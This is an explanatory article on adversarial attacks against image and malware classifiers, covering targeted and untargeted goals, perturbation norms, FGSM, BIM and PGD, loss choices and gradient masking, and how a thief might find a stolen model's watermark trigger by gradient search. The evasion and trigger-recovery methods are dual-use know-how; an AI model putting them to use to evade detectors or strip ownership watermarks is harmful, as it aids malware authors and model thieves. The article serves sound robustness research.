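# Targeted and untargeted adversarial misclassification: gradient and pseudo-gradient attacks, and their relation to watermark triggers

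## Classifiers, input gradients and watermarks

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. For example, a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to people after the change, but the classifier labels it an ostrich. The attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong class, and targeted if the attacker picks one in advance. People who send spam, hide malware or want to get past a face-recognition gate have reasons to cause such errors.

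A model's owner may also train it to give a chosen answer, usually an incorrect one, to a secret pattern or input called a watermark trigger, so that the owner can identify stolen copies. The owner creates this error deliberately, whereas adversarial examples exploit errors that nobody planned.

### From input to class

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, a list of numbers, to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have tested many of these attacks on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. There are ten classes, one for each digit.

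A neural network passes this list through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and ends with one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes. They can be positive or negative and of any size, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

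Suppose there are three classes, with logits 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct answer. For an input with true class y, the loss is −log p(y). It is zero when the network puts all its probability on the true class, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the first class is correct, 1.35 if the second is and 3.35 if the third is. The loss over a whole training set is the average of these values, and training reduces that average.

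The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem with a boundary that is easy to draw. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and it belongs to class 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 and to class 0 otherwise. The boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The point (0.60, 0.50) lies just inside class 1. If an attacker subtracts 0.06 from each number, the point moves to (0.54, 0.44), which is in class 0. When an input has 784 numbers, nobody can draw the boundary, so the attacker needs another way to find a direction that crosses it.

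### Two gradients

The gradient provides that direction. It lists how fast a quantity changes as each of a set of adjustable numbers increases slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes this gradient layer by layer, working backwards from the output. Each training step then moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, while the inputs stay fixed.

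An attacker instead fixes the weights and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. The resulting gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. A small step along this gradient makes the correct class less probable. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the chosen wrong class as the label and steps against the gradient to reduce it. The calculation takes little more computation than training already requires, since backpropagation only has to run one stage further to reach the pixels.

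The difference is plainest in a linear classifier, whose score is g(x) = w·x + b, with one weight for each input number. The gradient of g with respect to the weights is x, and its gradient with respect to the input is w. The best direction of attack is then the same for every input. Matters are less tidy in a neural network. For one with a single hidden layer and two classes, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, derive

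∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here g is the network's output, between 0 and 1, and hₖ is the output of hidden unit k. The weight vₖᵢ connects input i to that unit, and wₖ connects the unit to the output. Every path from the pixel to the output contributes a term, so an exact calculation needs all the weights. The factor g(1 − g) equals 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the output is 0.999. Where a network is very confident, its output can therefore be almost flat, which leaves little gradient for an attacker to follow.

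### What the attacker can see

Whether someone can compute the input gradient depends on their access to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its internals and can at most query it. Full knowledge includes the architecture, weights and training data, but the architecture and weights are enough to compute a gradient. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

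Black-box attackers may have score-only or label-only access. A score-only attacker sees the logits or probabilities for each input. They can't differentiate the model, but they can estimate its gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the scores change. A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class, which stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary, so most small changes have no visible effect. Both kinds of attacker can use a pseudo-gradient, a stand-in for the true gradient that they either estimate from the model's outputs or take from a differentiable substitute.

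White-box access is a strong assumption for an outsider attacking a commercial service. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. The assumption is much more natural for someone who has stolen a watermarked model, because they have a copy of it on their own computer.

### Measuring the change

Comparing attacks requires a definition of "small change". The perturbation δ is the altered input minus the original, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The table shows four commonly used norms for δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), a change to an input of four numbers.

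| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | How many inputs changed | two non-zero entries | 2 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line length | √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | max(0.3, 0.4) | 0.4 |

(Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged, but the name has stuck.)

Perturbation sizes for two attacks are comparable only if both are measured in the same norm. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 on all four measures. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ of 0.1, but an ℓ2 of 2.8 and an ℓ1 of 78.4.

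These numbers only approximate what an attacker cares about. For images, a norm is a rough proxy for what a person would notice. Biggio and colleagues argue that the measure should reflect the attacker's effort or cost, which for a spammer might be the number of words they can change before the message stops making sense.

### How small changes turned out to cause errors

Vassilev and colleagues trace early adversarial misclassification attacks to 1988, and to work in 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters. Modern research began in 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial inputs.

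Biggio and colleagues, whose paper first appeared that year, came to the problem from computer security. Their method alters a malicious file by following the input gradient to lower the classifier's "malicious" score, while keeping the file within a set distance of the original. On MNIST, a linear classifier classified an altered "3" as a "7", although the image only weakly resembled a 7. In a more practical test, they attacked a detector for malicious PDF files that used counts of about 100 keywords in each file's structure. The attack could only add keywords, because removing one tends to break a PDF.

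Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Because a linear model's input gradient is the same everywhere, the attack added the most heavily weighted keyword until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. The attack also worked without full access to the detector. The researchers trained a substitute on just 100 files labelled by the real detector, and attacks built on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often.

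Neural networks looked much more robust in these tests, but the flat regions described above explain much of the difference. For many malicious files, the gradient was so close to zero that the search stopped after a few steps. Adding a term that pulled the altered file towards known harmless ones let the search continue and made evasion more frequent. Part of the apparent robustness was therefore a failure of the search, and later evaluations of defences have also mistaken such failures for robustness.

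Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the change to an image with the smallest ℓ2 norm that would make a network assign a label they chose. On AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, they altered a varied set of photographs so that the network classified them all as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the changes were hard to see.

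The direction of a change to the input matters far more than its size, so general fragility does not explain the MNIST results. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, which an optimiser finds readily but random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit.

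They also found that many of these inputs fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. The error rates varied widely. Examples made for one small network with two hidden layers caused 20.3% errors in a similar network, while examples made for the second caused 6.6% errors in the first. Somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in either. Among linear classifiers, the error rate reached 87.1%. The errors are therefore not just a product of a single training run, though an attacker without access to a model can't rely on examples made for another model to fool it.

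### Stolen models and secret triggers

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it unlabelled inputs, recording its outputs and training a substitute on the resulting pairs. Jia and colleagues point out that this is difficult to prevent, because a thief's queries may look just like an honest customer's, and restricting the outputs makes the service worse for everybody. Extraction is often a step towards something else, since whoever holds the copy has its weights, and therefore the white-box access that the original service withheld.

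A watermark is meant to let the owner recognise such a copy afterwards. During training, the owner adds some inputs that contain a trigger and chooses their labels. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the trigger is a small white square in the corner of the image. The watermarked model classifies a "3" with the square as a "5", whereas an ordinary model usually still classifies it as a "3". If a suspect model also classifies 3s with the square as 5s far more often than chance would predict, the owner has grounds to claim it is a copy. When attackers use the same technique, it is called a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues also use a square of white pixels as their example of a backdoor pattern.

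All of this depends on the trigger staying secret, since a thief who knew it could filter it out or train the copy to ignore it. Jia and colleagues compare watermarks to cryptographic trapdoor functions, which are easy to check with the secret and extremely hard to work out without it. They argue that an image has too many dimensions to search by brute force. But random search couldn't reach the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 either, and they found them by using gradients.

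Jia and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves in an appendix. A targeted adversarial example and a trigger both make the model give a wrong answer that somebody chose, so a search designed to find adversarial examples might also find the trigger. A thief could start from a blank image, follow the input gradient of the stolen copy towards the suspected class, and see whether anything like the trigger appears.

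## What counts as untargeted and as targeted misclassification

In a targeted attack, as Jia and colleagues put it, "the mistake is chosen", while an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong class. Comparing how hard the two attacks are requires a rule for what counts as success and a way to limit the perturbation.

### Two goals, with and without a budget

Write f(x) for the class that the classifier outputs on input x, y for the true class, and t for the wrong class that a targeted attacker wants. The attacker can either work within a perturbation size ε fixed in advance, or look for the smallest perturbation that causes the error. This gives four problems:

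| | Untargeted | Targeted at class t |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y | find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) = t |
| Minimum norm | find the smallest ‖δ‖ with f(x + δ) ≠ y | find the smallest ‖δ‖ with f(x + δ) = t |

In all four, x + δ must be a valid input, so no pixel may go below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Their search uses continuous values, so they round the altered image before testing whether the attack worked.

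Because f(x) changes only at a decision boundary, it gives a gradient search nothing to follow, so attackers optimise a smooth stand-in, usually a loss. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a software library that tests classifiers, writes the two fixed-budget attacks as

untargeted: maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

targeted: minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

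An input can have a high loss and still be classified correctly. With ten classes and cross-entropy loss, the prediction must be correct if the true class has a probability above 0.5 (a loss below 0.69). If that probability is below 0.1 (a loss above 2.30), some other class must have a higher one, so the prediction must be wrong. Between those values the prediction may be right or wrong, and the evaluator has to check the predicted class.

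The fixed-budget and minimum-norm versions are linked because an attack with budget ε can succeed only if the minimum distance is at most ε. The minimum distances for a set of test inputs therefore determine the best possible result at every budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot the share of inputs whose minimum untargeted distance is greater than ε. At ε = 0 this curve gives the model's ordinary accuracy, and a fixed-budget test measures one point on it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking when the researchers changed ε from the usual benchmark value.

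Computing these minimum distances exactly is usually infeasible. An attack returns the smallest perturbation it finds, and the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the true minimum.

### Any wrong class, or one in particular

In terms of logits, the two conditions for success are

untargeted: z_i > z_y for at least one wrong class i

targeted: z_t > z_i for every other class i

An untargeted attack on a ten-class classifier succeeds if any of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the true class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the target class scores higher than all nine others, so raising it above the true class isn't enough if a third class scores higher still.

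Every error lands in some wrong class. The set of inputs that satisfy an untargeted attacker is therefore the union of the sets that would satisfy a targeted attacker, one set for each wrong class. The shortest distance to a union is the shortest distance to any of its parts, so

d_untargeted(x) = min over t ≠ y of d_t(x)

where d_t is the minimum distance to target t. This holds for any classifier and any norm. Choosing the class can never reduce the perturbation needed, and it increases it unless the target happens to be a nearest wrong class. With only two classes there is a single wrong answer and the goals coincide, as they did for the malicious-PDF detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked.

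It also follows from the equation that one can find the smallest perturbation by attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the smallest result. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of doing this. The full procedure takes nine runs per image on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Because searches can get stuck in practice, an untargeted run sometimes returns a larger perturbation than the best targeted run.

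### A three-class example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, both 0, and its true class is A. The logits are

z_A = 0

z_B = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1

z_C = −6x₁ + 8x₂ − 4

At the starting point, z_A, z_B and z_C are 0, −1 and −4, so the classifier correctly outputs A. An attacker has to raise z_B by 1 or z_C by 4 to match z_A. But z_C responds twice as strongly as z_B to changes in the input, so C is less than four times as far away as B.

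In ℓ2, the distance to a straight boundary is the gap in logits divided by the length of the weight vector. For B this is 1/√(3² + 4²) = 0.2, and for C it is 4/√(6² + 8²) = 0.4. In ℓ∞, the attacker may change both numbers by the full amount, each in the direction that raises the logit. One unit of perturbation raises z_B by 3 + 4 = 7 and z_C by 6 + 8 = 14, so the distances are 1/7 for B and 4/14 = 2/7 for C.

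The ℓ1 norm measures the total absolute change to the inputs, so the most efficient attack changes only the input with the largest weight, which is x₂ for both classes. B ties with A after a change of 1/4. The same calculation for C gives 4/8 = 0.5, and C does tie with A at the point (0, 0.5). But z_B has risen to 1 there, so the classifier outputs B.

To reach C, the attacker must also satisfy z_C ≥ z_B, which simplifies to −9x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 3. Raising x₂ alone would take a change of 0.75. Lowering x₁ raises C's logit and lowers B's, so changing both coordinates takes a smaller total change. The smallest is (−1/6, 3/8), where all three logits equal 0. Its ℓ1 size is 1/6 + 3/8 = 13/24, or about 0.542.

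| Norm | Nearest point of B | Distance | Nearest point of C | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 | (−0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | (1/7, 1/7) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−2/7, 2/7) | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 1/4) | 1/4 | (−1/6, 3/8) | 13/24 ≈ 0.542 |

(These points lie exactly on a boundary, where classes tie. Any tiny step further completes the error.)

In each row, the untargeted distance is the value in the B column. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, an untargeted attack or one targeted at B can succeed, but no attack can reach C. Limits on valid inputs can widen the gap between the distances to B and C. If both input numbers had to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker could not lower x₁, so the distance to C would be 0.75 in all three norms, while the distance to B would not change.

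### Choices that change the reported figures

Two papers can report different results for the same attack on the same model, and one reason is that they compare the new prediction against different classes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers require the classifier to get the original input right, while others count any change from the original prediction. Under the second rule, an attack that changes a model's label for a cat from "dog" to "cat" counts as a success, even though the model is now correct.

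Inputs that the model already misclassifies also affect the reported results. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an untargeted attack turns 40 of those into errors, the attack's success rate is 50% when only the initially correct images are counted. The error rate under attack over all 100 images is 60%. In a minimum-norm test, an image that is already misclassified has an untargeted distance of 0. If the average distance for the other 80 images is 0.5, including the 20 zeros lowers it to 0.4. For a targeted attack, a misclassified image has a distance of 0 only if its existing wrong label is the target.

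A targeted evaluation needs a rule for picking targets as well. Carlini and Wagner use three:

- **Average case:** draw the target at random from the wrong classes.
- **Best case:** attack every wrong class and report the easiest.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong class and report the hardest.

In the three-class example, the ℓ2 distance is 0.3 in the average case (over both targets), 0.2 in the best case and 0.4 in the worst case. The best-case distance is the same as the untargeted distance. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner save time by trying 100 random targets per image. This sample has only about a one in ten chance of including the easiest class, so the reported best-case distance will tend to be too large and the worst-case distance too small.

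Another common rule targets the class with the lowest logit on the original input, often called the least likely class. In the example this is C, which is also the hardest to reach. The least likely class is not always the hardest to reach, because distance depends on how steeply a logit rises as well as on where it starts. If C's weights were ten times larger, so that z_C = −60x₁ + 80x₂ − 4, C would still be the least likely class at the starting point, but its ℓ2 distance would be only 0.04, making it the easiest target.

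Evaluators also differ in the margin by which the wrong class must win. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, a parameter, κ, sets how far the target's logit must exceed the next highest. They normally set it to 0. Requiring a lead of 1 in the three-class example raises the ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed from 0.2 to 0.4 for B, and from 0.4 to 0.5 for C. Reaching B with that lead therefore takes as large a perturbation as reaching C without it, and the perturbation for C falls from twice that for B to 1.25 times.

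Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, argue that a real attacker has little reason to stop at the decision boundary and would use all of the allowed change to make the error as confident as possible. They therefore define the untargeted and targeted goals as maximising the lead within a fixed budget. They consider minimum-norm examples useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but less suitable for a security test. This seems right for an attacker limited only by the budget, though a minimum-norm attack is still the natural tool for comparing the distances to different classes.

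An average distance means little without the success rate, because leaving out failed attempts can distort it. In one set of Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the attack succeeded on 80% of images with the easiest target and only 18% with the hardest. The mean distance over successes alone fell from 4.55 for the easiest target to 2.93 for the hardest, as if the hardest class were closer. With a better objective function, the attack always succeeded, and the mean rose from 1.94 for the easiest target to 6.03 for the hardest.

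An attack's score should also match its goal. SecML-Torch scores its untargeted attack by the model's remaining accuracy, and its targeted attack by the share of images the model labels "dog", the chosen class. The library's own implementation succeeded on all five test images for both goals. But the targeted attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and the untargeted one only 0.1, so we can't conclude from these results that the goals are equally hard.

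Biggio and Roli describe a test of targeted attacks on a humanoid robot's vision system, which classified one altered image of a laundry detergent as a cup. Their curves show accuracy averaged over different targets. Any wrong label lowers accuracy, so the curves do not show how often the system gave the target label.

### Other uses of the word "targeted"

The terminology is less settled than these formulas suggest. In the 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues introduce adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker can change to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice". Taken literally, this covers only targeted attacks. A page later, they say that attacks may be targeted or untargeted, then list DeepFool, an untargeted method, among the notable ones. The broader usage fits the literature. In November 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition, which focuses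 on attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

A more serious conflict over the meaning of "targeted" comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted poisoning" for an attack that changes the model's answer on a small number of selected inputs, as opposed to one that degrades its performance on inputs in general. Here "targeted" describes which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and the attacker may or may not care which wrong class it outputs.

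*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced the term "error specificity" to deal with this. An error is specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong class, and generic if any wrong class will do. Biggio and Roli adopt the term, and keep "targeted" and "indiscriminate" to describe which inputs the attacker wants misclassified.

An attacker's choice of which inputs to have misclassified is independent of the choice of wrong class. Poisoning a model so that one particular photograph gets any wrong label is targeted poisoning with a generic error. A backdoor that makes a model label every image with a white square as a "5" has a specific error, but works on any image to which someone adds the square. Jia and colleagues use "targeted" for the choice of class.

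Sometimes, also, only one direction of error matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless programs flagged as malicious. An untargeted attack on harmless files would then measure an irrelevant error, even though the detector has only two classes.

### The goal and the search

An attacker who will accept any misclassification can still aim at particular classes while searching for one. The standard benchmark for robust image classifiers uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists in describing its own robustness tests. Two of the four aim at chosen classes, but the benchmark measures untargeted robustness, as the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Scionis and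 colleagues make the same distinction for minimum-norm attacks, where the target only guides the search and any misclassification found along the way counts as a success.

In the three-class example under ℓ1, an attacker aiming at C starts by raising x₂, because that increases z_C fastest. After a change of 0.25, the input reaches the boundary with B. For an untargeted attacker, this search has found the closest error, even though it was aimed at C. A targeted attacker who wants C must continue, and cannot reach it within a budget of 0.5.

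Some definitions do not separate the attacker's goal from the search method. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, describes a targeted attack as maximising the probability of the target label and an untargeted attack as minimising that of the correct one. Both descriptions are of search methods, and either method can end in a class that the attacker did not aim for. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to use both types of attack and to state which they are using. For a set of attacks like AutoAttack, evaluators have to state both which classes the search targeted and which answers counted as success.

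## Gradient attacks within a fixed perturbation budget

The best-known fixed-budget attacks all follow the input gradient, and they differ mainly in their steps and in the loss they use.

### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly linear:

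L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This step raises the linear approximation by ε‖g‖₁, and no other move within the budget raises it more. The targeted version steps down the loss for the chosen class:

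targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Only the ℓ∞ norm leads to a sign step. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same argument gives a step of length ε along the gradient, and under an ℓ1 budget, it puts the whole perturbation on the input coordinate whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude.

In the three-class example from the previous section, the starting point is (0, 0) and the cross-entropy gradient for the true class A is about (0.72, 1.17). Both entries are positive, so with ε = 0.15 the untargeted step goes to (0.15, 0.15). The logits of A, B and C there are 0, 0.05 and −3.7, so the classifier outputs B.

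For a step aimed at C, the gradient is about (6.72, −6.83), so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With ε = 0.15, the input reaches (−0.15, 0.15), where C's logit is −1.9 and the classifier still outputs A. With ε = 0.3, it reaches (−0.3, 0.3), where the logits are 0, −0.7 and 0.2, so the classifier outputs C. Both results fit the ℓ∞ distances calculated earlier, 0.143 for B and 0.286 for C.

If the inputs had to stay between 0 and 1, the step towards C would end at (0, 0.3) instead. B has the highest logit there, so the attack would cause an error but miss its target.

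Goodfellow and colleagues use the sign step to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the step changes the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out. With 784 weights of equal size, their typical effect is only √784 = 28 times that of changing a single pixel, while the sign step's is 784 times. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that their crafted changes did more damage than much larger random noise.

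For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the step is exactly the most damaging one within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a neural network trained on all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4%. They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because their behavior is too close to linear.

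### Many small steps

A neural network is only roughly linear, so a long step can overshoot the region where the linear approximation holds. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports error rates of about 63% to 69% for FGSM at every budget from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255, so a sixteenfold increase in the budget barely helped the attacker.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead take many short sign steps and recompute the gradient after each. In their basic iterative method (BIM), the attacker starts at the original image and repeats

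untargeted: xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

targeted: xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, t)))

If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation moves it back to the nearest value within ε. It also keeps each pixel within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one level per step. With ε = 16, they took 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to change by ε.

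They added the targeted version because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be dull, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. As the target they took the class that the network considered least likely. A tutorial from the software company MathWorks, *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification*, shows the contrast on a photograph of a golden retriever. An untargeted FGSM step of one brightness level turned the network's answer into "Labrador retriever". Twenty-five targeted steps, with a budget of five levels, turned it into "great white shark". (The tutorial's targeted attack minimises squared error rather than cross-entropy, and its code limits δ without checking that the pixels stay valid.)

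Iterating makes attacks much more effective on ImageNet. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that repeated steps towards the least likely class cause misclassification in more than 99% of cases, although the model may not assign the misclassified image to that class. Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of these methods guarantees an error.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same updates. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a general way to maximise a loss over a set of allowed perturbations:

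untargeted: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

targeted: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, t)))

Here Π is projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in the set. For ℓ∞, this is the same as BIM's clipping. For ℓ2, the attacker steps along the normalised gradient instead of its sign, and projection scales any perturbation longer than the budget down to that length. For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so with a budget of 0.25 it becomes (0.15, 0.2).

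In practice, PGD differs from BIM in where the search begins. Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point within the budget and repeat it from other random points, in case one start leads to a poor result. Writers use the names loosely, however, and the MathWorks tutorial uses both for the same method.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to see how much the starting point matters. The searches ended at points far apart from one another, but with very similar losses and no outliers. Some of the perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM's linear approximation of the loss can't fully explain them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does.

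They then used PGD for adversarial training, in which each step attacks the images and then trains the network to classify the altered versions correctly. Their conjecture held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, lowered its accuracy under attack from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. For some other defences, PGD results were badly misleading.

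### Bounding a perturbation does not minimise it

BIM and PGD keep the perturbation within ε but do not minimize it, though people often describe them as if they did. In the appendix on adversarial search, Jia and colleagues cite both methods as ways to create adversarial samples "with minimum perturbation". This slip does not affect the result of their experiment, which used a different attack.

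Sign steps tend to use up the perturbation budget. Kurakin and colleagues chose their number of steps so that an image could reach the edge of the budget. In the three-class example, an untargeted FGSM step with ε = 0.5 ends at (0.5, 0.5), which is classified as B, but it changes each input 3.5 times as much as necessary.

An attacker can use a fixed-budget attack to estimate the smallest perturbation that works by running it at different values of ε. If the attack succeeds at one budget and fails at a smaller one, the next run uses the budget halfway between them, and the halving repeats. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does this with BIM, taking 20 steps at each budget when the attacker has full access to the model.

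Suppose the attacker in the three-class example wants C and knows that ε = 0.4 is enough. The search then goes as follows:

| Run | ε | C's logit at (−ε, ε) | Result | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.2 | fails | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | succeeds | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.5 | fails | 0.25 to 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.275 | −0.15 | fails | 0.275 to 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2875 | 0.025 | succeeds | 0.275 to 0.2875 |

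The true distance, 2/7 ≈ 0.2857, lies in the final range. In a neural network, the lower end of such a range is unreliable because the attack may fail even when an adversarial example exists within the budget. This approach also restarts the attack at every budget, whereas dedicated minimum-norm attacks adjust the perturbation size as they run.

### When cross-entropy gives no direction

An attack can also fail because its loss is flat. Croce and Hein write the input gradient of cross-entropy as

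∇ₓL(x, y) = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over i ≠ y

If the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is nearly zero. Floating-point arithmetic may then round the gradient to exactly zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, the attack step doesn't change the input.

Multiplying all the logits in the three-class example by 1,000 produces this failure, which is a simple case of gradient masking. The classifier still gives the same answer for every input, and B is still only 1/7 away. But the logits at the starting point are now 0, −1,000 and −4,000, so a computer rounds A's probability to exactly 1. The computed cross-entropy gradient is then zero, and an untargeted FGSM step leaves the input unchanged, whatever the budget.

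Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much stronger. Even an improved version of PGD with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

A targeted attack with cross-entropy avoids this problem at the start, when the target's probability is close to 0 and the true class's is close to 1. The gradient is then roughly ∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_t, with no small factor shrinking it. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) proves that the gradient vanishes only as the model becomes confident in the target, by which time the attack has succeeded. In the rescaled example, a step aimed at B with ε = 0.15 still reaches B. A targeted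 attack can therefore find an error that an untargeted one misses.

Other losses avoid the problem by using logits directly. The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the gap between two logits. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced, divides one such gap by another. In the table, z₍₁₎ is the highest logit, z₍₃₎ the third highest and z₍₄₎ the fourth. All six formulas are written so that the attacker maximises them.

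| Loss | Untargeted | Targeted at t |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | log p_t |
| Margin (CW) | max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, minus z_y | z_t minus max over i ≠ t of zᵢ |
| DLR | (max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | (z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2) |

Each margin is positive exactly when its attack succeeds. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 also multiplies the margin by 1,000, so extreme scaling could in principle still cause numerical trouble. Rescaling the logits does not change the DLR loss, which is −1/4 at the starting point of the three-class example both before and after.

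The targeted DLR loss can't reuse the untargeted denominator, because that would equal the numerator whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. The loss would then be constant at −1, with zero gradient. The targeted denominator avoids this by also using the fourth-largest logit, so the loss needs at least four classes. Its numerator compares the target only with the true class, so an attacker must still check that the model predicts the target and not some other class.

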